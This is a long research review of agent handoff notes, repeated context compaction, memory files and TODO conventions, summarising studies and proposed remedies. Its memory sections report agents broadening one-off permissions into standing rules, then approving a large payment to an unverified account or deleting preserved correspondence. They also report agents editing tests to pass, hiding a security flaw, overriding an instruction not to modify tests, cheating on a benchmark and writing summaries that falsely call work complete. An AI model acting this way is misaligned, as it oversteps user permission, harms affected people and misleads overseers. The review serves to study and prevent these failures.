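| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

For GPT-6 Astra, notes written from the full record recovered 82% of the loss. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, they recovered only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarizing a full record.

These percentages may be somewhat too high for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each world had only three sequences per condition, so a list of the ten worst worlds will include some where the Relay chain was unlucky. Fresh runs on those worlds would score higher even if access to the record made no difference. A fairer figure comes from all 56 worlds, where access to the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%. For GPT-6 Astra, on the 29 worlds tested, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54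 marks lost.

### All six models lose

Every model scored lower in the chain than alone. The table covers all 56 worlds for every model except DeepSeek, which Liu tested on 31. "Share lost" is the handoff loss divided by the model's gain from its full history (Memory minus Solo). The last column shows how many lives a single agent needed to match the score of the eighth agent in the chain.

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share lost | Eight generations equal |
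|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 lives |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 lives |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 lives |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 lives |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 lives |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 lives |

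For four of the six models, eight generations were equivalent to about four lives. The chains learned, and on average they were still improving in the last life, so notes of this length are far better than no notes.

A model's ability to learn is partly separate from its ability to pass on what it learned. GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from its history than GPT-6 Luna did, but lost a larger share of that gain in the chain.

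The chain lost more in worlds that took longer to work out. Liu grouped the worlds by the life in which GPT-6.1 Sol first won with its full history. The chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds where that win came within two lives, 0.62 marks in the 20 where it came in the third or fourth, and 1.01 marks in the 23 where it came later or never.

Weaker models lost little in the worlds that were hardest for all models, because they had learned little there to pass on. They lost more in worlds that the strongest models found easy. With a better model, the loss therefore shifts to harder problems, and the model might not need notes on the easier ones.

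### What the notes leave out

Because each world's rules form a short list of facts, Liu could check the notes directly. A separate model read a note and answered a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of facts recorded correctly in the Relay notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, then stopped rising.

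If a note stated a fact correctly, the next one did too in 89% of cases. If a fact was missing, the next note included it only 14% of the time. Errors were rare, but 60% of wrong statements appeared again in the next note, and writers corrected 16%.

Liu's explanation is that a note contains the conclusions its writer has reached, but some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the evidence is a set of observations that no single agent can interpret. Each writer leaves its observations out because it doesn't know they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

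The price server from the running example could cause the same problem. Suppose an agent sees a request time out at ten past midnight and notes that the server "sometimes fails". Two days later, the agent in the next session sees another failure at twenty past midnight and notes that it "still sometimes fails". Neither note mentions the time, because one failure gives no reason to think that the hour matters. Someone with both logs, or a careful author who remembered the first failure, could have written "slow after midnight" after the second.

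If this explanation is right, telling the writer to write better notes should help little, since the writer doesn't yet know what to say. That is roughly what happened with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds:

| Change to the Relay notes | Limit | Score with the plain request | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one | 300 characters | 1.65 | 1.98 |
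| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 characters | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 characters | 2.48 | 1.95 |
| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 1,500 characters | 3.83 | 3.49 |

A longer note helped much more than any instruction. With the plain request, the score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, and doubling that limit added nothing. Liu suggests that a longer note partly replaces the record because it has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A writer that had the record itself scored 3.47 at both lengths.

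A shortage of space doesn't seem to explain the 0.82 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost to a single compression. The writer had the full record and room to spare, but left out something that an agent playing from the record could use.

Notes in the failing chains contained many details of single games. On GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, 65% of the text in its late notes described a single game, and only 16% stated true general rules. On ten worlds without a loss, the figures were 48% and 44%. But GPT-6 Astra's notes had the same share of single-game details (53%) in both groups of worlds, which is evidence against the idea that such details crowd out the rules.

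### The record and the author

An author who comes back to a "fix later" note remembers the work. Liu's comparison of Memory with Record relay tests what happens when new authors take over without that memory. The agents in the Record relay had never played the world before and couldn't see their predecessors' reasoning, yet for GPT-6.1 Sol they scored as well as the agent that had played throughout. In these worlds, the damage comes from losing the record rather than from replacing the author.

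GPT-6 Astra even did slightly better with fresh agents, though the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. If the difference is real, perhaps a fresh agent reads the evidence without the wrong conclusions that the original agent had drawn from it.

All the agents in a chain were the same model, so the test was closer to a new session than to a new colleague, and it doesn't show that authorship is irrelevant in general. Ganz and colleagues did switch models, and found that a strong model could do worse with a weaker one's full log than without it. The estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol is also imprecise, because with ten worlds the data are compatible with a loss or a gain of about half a mark from changing the agent.

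Every agent also received instructions to play the world and, where notes were in use, to write one. Nobody had to notice an old problem or decide whose job it was, as a TODO comment requires of its author.

Naur thought that documentation alone could not revive the theory of a program. The Record relay agents formed a working theory without talking to anyone, but they worked from a complete history of what happened, which few software teams had in 1985. Their worlds were also small enough for the whole theory to fit in two or three sentences. Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering.

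### Chains of people

The design follows an experiment in which people lost much less. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. The games resembled old Atari titles and had four to six levels each. In one, the player had to find a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next person did.

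People in the first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about one and a half more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after about the same number of lives. The games that took individuals longer to learn also took the chains longer, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of learning curves. The correlation alone doesn't show that the chains learned equally fast, because two groups can find the same games hard even if one learns more slowly.

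Several differences could explain why Liu's chains did worse:

- Each generation of people replayed the same levels, so a message could describe the solution to a level as well as the rules. The models met a new version every time.
- People had two lives before they wrote, so they could test an idea from the first life in the second.
- The human messages could grow, from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. The models had to stay within 300 characters, and did much better when they had more room.
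- People started from the previous message and edited it. About 80% of their edits were additions, so useful advice often survived a player who did badly.

Editing an inherited note is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 0.33 marks when it had to edit one. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their solo players came from a separate study and may have explored more freely because they had unlimited lives. They also note that solo players could restart from the level they had reached, whereas every new player in a chain had to begin at the first level. People could play Liu's worlds through a graphical interface, which would allow a direct comparison, but none has been published.

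*Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) used mathematical models and laboratory experiments to study when knowledge builds up along a chain of learners. It could build up when learners told each other how plausible different hypotheses were, but watching what earlier learners did was not enough. A ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas seems to give the next agent the same kind of information, yet it didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol. A likely reason is that a writer can only rate hypotheses that have occurred to it.

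### Summaries of summaries in longer work

A coding harness that compacts a long session more than once works much like the Relay. Each new summary covers the previous summary and the work done since, and the original history is gone. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning after a compaction that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

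Two small experiments outside coding support the same conclusion. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) put 20 project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, into a simulated conversation. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules survived, compared with 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The summaries also became shorter relative to the original with each round, so part of the loss may come from the shorter length rather than the repeated summarizing.

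In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) had a very small model read a document containing twelve facts. The model later recalled between 33% and 56% of them when it relied on repeated summaries, and about 95% when it could look up the original text. The document stated the facts outright, so the test covers forgetting but not the slow discovery of a rule.

In real coding work, the files preserve much of what a summary omits. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They replaced the agent's history partway through each task with a summary a tenth as long and let it continue. Across twelve summarizing models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. The test was strict because the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed.

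On coding tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 64.0% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came three quarters of the way through. In web research, where the findings existed only in the history, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Some summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common in runs where the agent stopped too early.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated compaction on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however often the harness compacted their history. Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it didn't improve the scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with the file on one benchmark.

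This seems to contradict Liu's advice to keep the raw record and give it to whoever writes the next summary. But the agents in these tasks knew the goal from the start and could see their progress in the files, so the record had less to add. They also had to choose to open the saved history, whereas the writer in the Compaction relay had it in view. Claude Code also leaves that choice to the agent. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), its message after a compaction includes a note that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript.

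Liu's method is also limited by the length of the record. Eight lives of a text game produce a short one, but a coding project can produce far more text than fits in a context window. The writer would then have to search the record or read it in parts, and could again miss a pattern spread across several sessions.

Files can't replace everything that a summary leaves out. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening instructions. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. The average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of the rise may reflect which models compacted most often. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before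 the first compaction.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Code that obeys an instruction like "don't retry requests to the price server" contains no sign of it. If a summary omits that instruction, a later session that adds the missing timeout may well add a retry too.

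## Memory notes that turn one request into a standing rule

The notes in Liu's chains left out facts that the next agent needed. A note can also do harm by turning one request into a general rule. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a scratch file without asking first, and the agent writes down that this user doesn't like to be asked. The next session may involve a payment or a production database, and the agent will start it with that note in its context window.

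*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. The name refers to cases where an agent applies memory from a harmless interaction too broadly and then behaves unsafely or unreliably. This can happen without an attacker or a false memory.

### Permission to skip one question

Liang and colleagues gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a TODO file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent first asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to ask, in one of six phrasings (for example, "you don't need to keep asking me"). After finishing the chore, the agent saved a note to a memory file. Each model went through all 120 combinations of chore and phrasing.

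In one session, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. When the agent warned that this could not be undone, the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent's note began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and mentioned deletions only as an example.

Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes contained a standing rule, meaning one phrased to apply in future sessions. A judge model also compared each note with the instruction behind it on a five-level scale, ranging from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission that included irreversible actions affecting other people. The judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

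The same thing happened when the user set a priority instead of waiving a question. After the user said "you should prioritize speed here", 77% to 99% of notes, depending on the model, recorded speed as a lasting goal. Only 32 of 575 notes limited it to the current task, as the user's "here" had.

The set-up somewhat encouraged general notes. The agent had instructions to keep a note about the user that would help in future sessions, and a remark about one deleted file would hardly help. "You don't need to keep asking me" can also reasonably mean a lasting preference, at least for small chores. But neither point justifies a general permission for irreversible actions. The model also matters, since only 15% of the permission notes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 contained a standing rule.

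### Later sessions with more at stake

To test the effect of these notes, Liang and colleagues started new sessions where the harness automatically loaded a note, much as Claude Code loads its auto memory. They used 200 simulated tasks, half from coding and half from everyday life. In each task, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before acting, and its instructions told it to be careful with irreversible actions. A judge model rated the stakes of the original chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9.

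The table shows how often agents in the coding tasks acted without asking. Some sessions had no memory, and others had the full transcript of the chore instead of the note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
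| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

With notes, the rates in everyday tasks were within nine percentage points of these, although every note came from a coding chore. In both the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model did better. Fable 5 did best, but even its rate rose.

One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. With the note about the benchmark results in memory, Sonnet 4.6 applied the configuration in all ten runs. Without memory, it questioned the account and never applied the configuration.

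Another 100 tasks had no user to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Permission to skip a question doesn't cover skipping such a check. Sonnet 4.6 still acted without checking in 66% of coding runs with permission notes and 72% with priority notes, compared with less than 1% without memory.

Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents had only one short memory file, whereas a deployed agent may draw on many notes from a long history.

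Agents can also keep using a method where it no longer fits. In another experiment, they spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests for correct code that they could not edit. Their notes often recorded a procedure, such as changing the test whenever it didn't match the code. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the code was wrong and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights.

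In 82.3% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3.2% of runs without memory and 0.8% with transcripts. This left the project with a passing test and a hidden security hole, which is worse for the next reader than a failing test or a TODO.

Notes from those repair sessions also affected how often agents cheated on a benchmark that can't be passed honestly because its tests contradict the specification. Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs with the notes and 29% without them, while Fable 5 barely changed (19% with, 18% without). In one run, Sonnet 5 had explicit instructions not to modify the tests, but it cited its notes, dismissed the instruction as "boilerplate" and deleted the assertion that kept it from passing.

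### What the writer remembers and the reader doesn't

A person who writes "skip confirmation" in a notebook usually remembers that it applied only to that afternoon's clean-up. The note is shorthand, like the TODO "handle timeouts", and its writer can fill in what it omits. A later agent has only the words, so it could take them as permission to skip confirmation for a payment too.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a memory note can lead an agent to apply a request too broadly. In the first, the writer drops a condition. Suppose one in 20 later tasks is a small clean-up like the original, and acting without asking would be harmful in the other 19. An agent that exactly follows the note "skip confirmation" would do harm in 95% of tasks, but it would do none if the note said "skip confirmation for small clean-ups". In the second, the note keeps its condition, but the reader still infers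 a broader rule.

The transcript results show that readers do this too. Even with a transcript, which contains everything the user said and the chore they said it about, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in a third of the coding tasks. In 47 tasks where it had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted without asking about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why batches have this effect. The missing context accounts for only part of the problem.

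Opus 4.7 wrote a memory note that began with "Do not ask for confirmation on destructive/irreversible actions". In the same note, it quoted the user's words, "you don't need to confirm with me on this", and explained that "this" was the deletion of a scheduled job, so a careful reader could have seen that the rule went much further than the request. With that note, the agent skipped an optional check in all ten runs of a later task and, in the simulation, deleted eleven years of correspondence under a preservation order.

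### A note with a scope and an end

After a user had it delete a TODO file, Sonnet 4.6 wrote: "Prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts — just handle tasks directly." The same note could have recorded who asked, for which task, and when the permission lapsed (the date here is invented):

```text
Who asked: the owner of this working directory, on 3 November
Task: delete the TODO file in that directory
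Their words: "Just handle it, don't ask."
Lapsed: as soon as the file was deleted
Other tasks: decide afresh whether to ask
```

A later session has little need for this note because the permission expired within a minute, so the agent could just as well have written nothing. The record is useful mainly if the user says the same thing after several more chores, because that would be evidence of a real preference.

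Liang and colleagues recommend notes of this kind but did not test them. They suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. They also suggest that the harness ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action.

The results give mixed evidence on whether narrower notes would help. Notes the judge rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. These figures presumably come from Sonnet 4.6, the only model with rates that high. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models did, but it still took more unsafe actions with those notes than it did without memory.

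Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules when its memory file already contained a long, unrelated profile of the user, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. Notes that still contained a standing rule were about as harmful as before. So the wording seems to matter, unless the notes without one left the permission out entirely.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides how long a user's correction should apply, then stores it accordingly. The system stores no lasting rule from "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", but it turns "In this project, do not add new dependencies" into a rule for that project. The experiments measure how often agents break rules they should follow, but not how often they apply a rule where it doesn't belong.

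In a small test based on one developer's past corrections, agents with an ordinary memory system violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied. Agents ignore many notes but follow others too eagerly, possibly because many of the tested preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, add work, while permission to skip a check reduces it.

An expiry date works only if something enforces it. Ding and colleagues found that existing memory systems have ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems, then had agents make a decision that the policy governed. In trials on two systems that returned the revoked policy, one of them with its default filter switched off, agents took the action the new policy prohibited 43.1% of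 the time.

Telling the agents to ignore superseded facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was the old one. When the system filtered out revoked records before the agents read anything, the rate fell to zero. Filtering also looks safer than putting an expiry date in the note. The agent could at least see the date, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can affect an answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one.

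### Records that are no longer true

A note can have the right scope and still become false. "The price server is slow after midnight" stops being true when the company replaces the server, but the note stays in the memory file. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 100 real coding sessions and found 40 likely instances in which an agent kept acting on old information despite evidence against it, followed by a failed task, a correction from the user or an unsafe change. The count is rough because a model did the initial search.

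StateWise, their remedy, checks the agent's memory before an action takes effect. In one of their examples, the memory wrongly records that a branch of the project is unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise then takes these steps:

1. It removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the decision depended on that record.
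2. It checks whether those records are still true. It looks up facts that software can observe, such as whether the branch is protected, and asks the developer about anything that depends on their intentions.
3. It corrects the false record in the stored memory and keeps the old value and the new evidence as history.
4. The agent plans again from the corrected memory, and a separate check examines the new plan. Here the agent opens a pull request instead.

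Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, changing one record in the agent's memory. In 25 of the tasks, the correct outcome was to stop.

| Agent's memory | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| False record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

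Deleting a doubtful note prevents most of the harm but doesn't restore the information the agent needs. Asking a person to approve each action also prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, because rejecting a bad plan doesn't give the agent a better one. Reminding the agent to inspect the current files raised correct outcomes only slightly, to 42.0%, and 15.3% of runs still included unsafe actions.

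StateWise did better than the plain agent with a correct record, so its benefit can't come only from undoing the planted error. Perhaps the extra checks also let the agent act on facts it would otherwise have been too cautious to rely on.

StateWise corrects the stored record, so later sessions also benefit. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and files between tasks and keeping only the memory. The agent completed all three later tasks correctly and safely in 90.6% of sequences when the record was repaired during the first task, and in none when the false record was left in place.

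StateWise also treats a record as defective if it belongs to a different task or project, so in principle it could catch an overbroad permission. It would have to ask the user, since no file shows what "don't ask" was meant to cover. Peng and colleagues did not test it on notes like those in *The Memory Trap*. They planted one error at a time and simulated the developers' answers. Someone must also specify in advance which kinds of record matter for which actions and how to check them, which is easier for a protected branch than for a remark about a user's preferences.

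## Proposals for changing the convention

StateWise repairs bad notes after an agent has written them. Other proposals would change how agents mark unfinished work, where they record what they know, and when they may leave work for later. Most of the proposed working rules come from practitioners who have not measured their effect. The training methods have been tested, but mainly on handoffs within a single task.

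### Gaps that tools can find

*A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) proposes replacing TODO comments with gaps that are part of the program. In the programming language Bosque, a person or an agent can write `?_`, called a hole, where code is missing. The hole can carry a description, conditions the finished code must meet, and links to example inputs and outputs.

Their example is a function that converts a weather forecast from American to metric units. Precipitation is optional in the metric version, so somebody must decide whether zero inches becomes zero millimetres or no value. A developer who wants to work on something else might write a line that stops the program, with the comment "Not Implemented". A hole lets the developer skip the conversion but still record the decision, as a condition that zero precipitation produces no value. Software can check the code against that condition once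 it is written, whereas a comment saying the same thing helps only if somebody reads it.

When the running program reaches a hole, the proposed system would take these steps:

1. It looks for a stored example with the same input and reuses its output.
2. If there is none, a language model generates an output or writes the missing function.
3. The system checks a generated output against the declared types and conditions. For example, it rejects a temperature range whose low is above its high.
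4. If several answers look plausible, it can ask the user.

Rust's `todo!()` stops the program when execution reaches it. Letting the program continue past a hole, or marked gap in the code, is convenient for trying out unfinished software, but it can hide the gap from users. Suppose `fetch_prices` has a hole where the code should decide what to return when the server doesn't answer. If the program continued with an invented price list, that list could match every declared type and still be wrong. Marron and Barr describe a vision and report no measurements. Holes also mark only the gaps that their author noticed and chose to admit.

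A cheaper option is to keep ordinary comments and check them with a linter, a program that enforces style rules. Keleher, in *You should lint your TODOs*, sorts the comments into four types:

- A task that nobody can do yet, such as removing an old interface that some clients still use, gets `TODO`, an owner and a date.
- Code meant only for local debugging gets `DEV_ONLY`, and automatic checks refuse to let it into the shared repository.
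- Work that must happen before a feature is finished gets `BLOCKER` and the feature's name.
- An idea for tidying the code becomes an ordinary comment that explains what is confusing.

Because the owner and date have a fixed format, a script can send a reminder when the task is due. The reminder is the cue that Parnin and Rugaber found missing from TODO comments. But a session that ended in December can't receive a reminder in March, so the owner has to be a person, a team or a scheduled job that starts a new session.

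A linter can check a comment's form but not its content, so "TODO alice 2027-03-01 fix this" would pass. An agent whose comment fails the check can also satisfy it by deleting the comment, which leaves the flaw in place without a warning.

### A place for each fact

The University of Texas at Austin teaches a rule for deciding where a fact about a project belongs. In UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides, students ask four questions in order and stop at the first yes:

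1. Can the repository enforce it? Then it goes into code, a test or a configuration file.
2. Must every future session know it before acting? Then it goes into AGENTS.md, an instruction file that loads at the start of every session.
3. Does it explain a lasting decision? Then it goes into HISTORY.md, a dated log that agents search when they need a reason.
4. Is it only the current status or the next step? Then it goes into an issue, a plan or a handoff note, which somebody closes or deletes when the task is done.

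Anything else belongs in a commit message or nowhere, which is where the slides expect most facts to end up.

The order follows from how much effort and context space each place requires. Somebody writes a test once, and the computer runs it from then on. Every line of AGENTS.md takes up space in the context window of every later session, including unrelated ones. An entry in HISTORY.md takes up no space there until an agent looks it up.

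The slides illustrate the rule with a bug in the course's own repository. On a Monday, an agent used a Git command to find the project's main folder, but on students' Windows computers the command printed its path in a form that Python couldn't use. The repair took 40 minutes and included one wrong fix. On Wednesday, an agent in a new session wrote the same line. AGENTS.md now has a warning that covers when the problem arises, what to do instead and what happens otherwise. HISTORY.md explains why the obvious repair fails, so that nobody removes the working one while tidying the code.

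This is one project's experience, and the course includes no comparison with projects that don't follow the rule. The rule also creates upkeep, because whoever removes the cause of a warning has to delete the warning in the same change, or AGENTS.md will mislead every later session.

### Finish or ask

The course's rule covers where to record a fact, but not whether an agent may leave work undone. A developer who blogs as yunjeongiya and runs 16 Claude Code sessions in parallel wrote a rule that forbids temporary patches and phrases such as "next PR" and "tests later". Under this rule, an agent must finish what it starts. If the work really needs splitting, the agent must ask the user before putting any of it off. The developer says the rule works but has not measured its effect.

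Asking the user is difficult when they are asleep or busy. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark around this problem, with 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client about an incomplete request, then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, and its software passed every test in 67 of the tasks. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89), though a more capable model would probably do better at both.

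The original Upwork conversations also support asking early. In conversations where clients revealed requirements missing from their first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter.

But an agent can't ask in advance about a slow server that it discovers only during testing. The user could decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers its question. For instance, the agent might leave out the doubtful part and list it at the top of the pull request.

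### The timeout TODO, rewritten

The author of "TODO: handle timeouts" knows several things, and the course's questions send them to different places:

| What the author knows | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A silent server must not freeze the program | Code and a test |
| Repeated requests slow the server further, so the function must not retry | The same test, which can count the requests |
| A 10-second limit was too short after midnight | A dated entry in HISTORY.md |
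| Nobody has decided what the price chart should show when there are no prices | A question to the user, then an issue if the user wants to wait |

AGENTS.md gets nothing, because a test can enforce the ban on retries. The finished code and its test might look like this, where `silent_server` is a test server that accepts requests and never answers:

```python
def fetch_prices(url):
    response = requests.get(url, timeout=30)
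    return response.json()

def test_silent_server(silent_server):
    with pytest.raises(requests.Timeout):
        fetch_prices(silent_server.url)
    assert silent_server.request_count == 1
```

Suppose the user would rather wait until somebody has measured how slow the server gets. The agent can then leave the timeout out, with a comment that a stranger could act on:

```python
# TODO (issue 412, due 2027-01-15): This call has no timeout, so it
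# hangs if the price server never answers. The server is slow after
# midnight, and retries slow it further. Ana agreed to wait for
# measurements.
```

A linter can check the issue number and the date, and the issue can name an owner. Writing the note and the issue takes longer than adding `timeout=30`, so under these rules the agent has a good reason to fix a gap this small instead of deferring it.

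### Rewarding a summary by what follows

Instructions help only if the model follows them, so developers can also train the model to write notes that help it continue. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes OpenAI's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI saw it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours, but doesn't explain in the announcement how training rewarded the compaction summaries.

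The company behind the code editor Cursor has been more specific about its own model, Composer. According to Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, each training attempt works like this:

1. Composer works on a task until its context reaches a set length.
2. The harness asks for a summary, and Composer writes one.
3. Composer carries on with the summary in place of the history, and may summarize several more times.
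4. When the attempt ends, it receives one reward, which applies to everything Composer wrote, including the summaries.

Suppose Composer learns in its first context window that retries slow the price server. If its summary includes this and the finished program passes the tests, training makes such a summary more likely. If the summary omits this and Composer then adds a retry that fails the tests, training makes that summary less likely.

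Cassano and Rush compared the trained model with a carefully written summarizing prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000 and halved the errors that compaction caused on Cursor's own benchmark.

They also published a summary from a run in which Composer had to get the game Doom working on a simulated processor. It ends with a list of what is "still broken / to do for the next assistant". The list records that the expected image file never appeared and where the program stopped, and it includes a suggestion to find out what calls the function `abort`. Composer went on to solve the task. An agent with no memory of the earlier work could start from this list, but not from "TODO: handle timeouts".

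*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters to train the summaries themselves. It also gives the final reward to every part of an attempt, but reduces the credit for parts written long before the end. For example, if each later token reduced the credit by 0.01%, a summary followed by 5,000 tokens would get about 61% of the full amount. Without this correction, training would treat an early summary as if the task had ended right after it.

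The table shows the success rates of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, when its history could be compacted:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained on the summaries too | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training on the summaries made them longer and more detailed, while the model trained without that step wrote shorter ones. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, have since used the method. Some poor summaries still described the work as complete because the tests passed, although the program broke an explicit requirement. Others presented temporary debugging code as the final solution.

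The final reward is also weak evidence about the quality of any single summary, since an unrelated mistake may follow a good summary and a careful successor may make up for a bad one. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a more direct measure, comparing what the model does after reading the summary with what it would do with the full history.

Suppose the model's next step is either to wait longer for the price server or to retry. With the full history, it would wait with a probability of 0.9 and retry with a probability of 0.1. After a summary that omits the effect of retries, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. After one that includes it, they are 0.85 and 0.15. For each option, the measure multiplies the probability after the summary by the logarithm of its ratio to the probability with the full history, then adds the results:

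```text
Without the fact: 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10) = 0.75
With the fact:    0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.01
```

The less the summary changes the model's behaviour, the smaller the number and the higher the reward. The real method adds up these differences for every token the model writes until the next compaction. It also trains the model to act later as it would have with the full history.

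Compared with training on the final reward alone, this raised a small model's success rate from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified and from 58.2% to 62.8% on a web research benchmark. Gains of this size required both parts. When only the summaries received the extra reward, success rose to 47.9% on the coding tasks and fell to 56.7% on the research tasks.

A summary can earn this reward by preserving a mistake. If the full history would lead the model to declare the task finished too early, a faithful summary will too. Jiang and colleagues keep the final task reward alongside the new one, which should limit the problem.

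Training can also cover notes in files, which are closer to the progress files that coding agents already use. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a small model keep any files it chose, but required it to update one called CONTINUATION.md before the harness cleared its context. They rewarded the model only for succeeding at the task. It succeeded in 54.4% of tasks across four kinds of work, against 48.0% for the same model trained with CompactionRL. The share of episodes in which it chose to store something, looked it up and used it rose from 8.0% early in training to 20.9% near the end.

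In a follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a larger model scored every token the small model wrote, including its notes, and the small model trained on these scores without any task reward. It succeeded on 64.6% of a revised set of tasks, compared with 54.2% when trained on task reward. As in RECAP, feedback on the writing itself seems to teach the model more than a single result at the end.

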